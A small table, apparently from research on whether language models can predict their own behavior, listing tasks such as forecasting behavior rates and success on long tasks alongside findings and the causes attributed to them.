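| Rates of behavior, from a description | An outsider with the model's record did better | Training, since simulating a rate is costly for anyone |
| Rates of behavior, after training on one's own record | Learning the record changed the behavior | Self-reference, slight in some models |
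| Overconfidence on long tasks | Past success rates gave better forecasts | Training |
| Which attempt at the same task will succeed | No predictor can tell before the attempts diverge | Chance, the same for every predictor |
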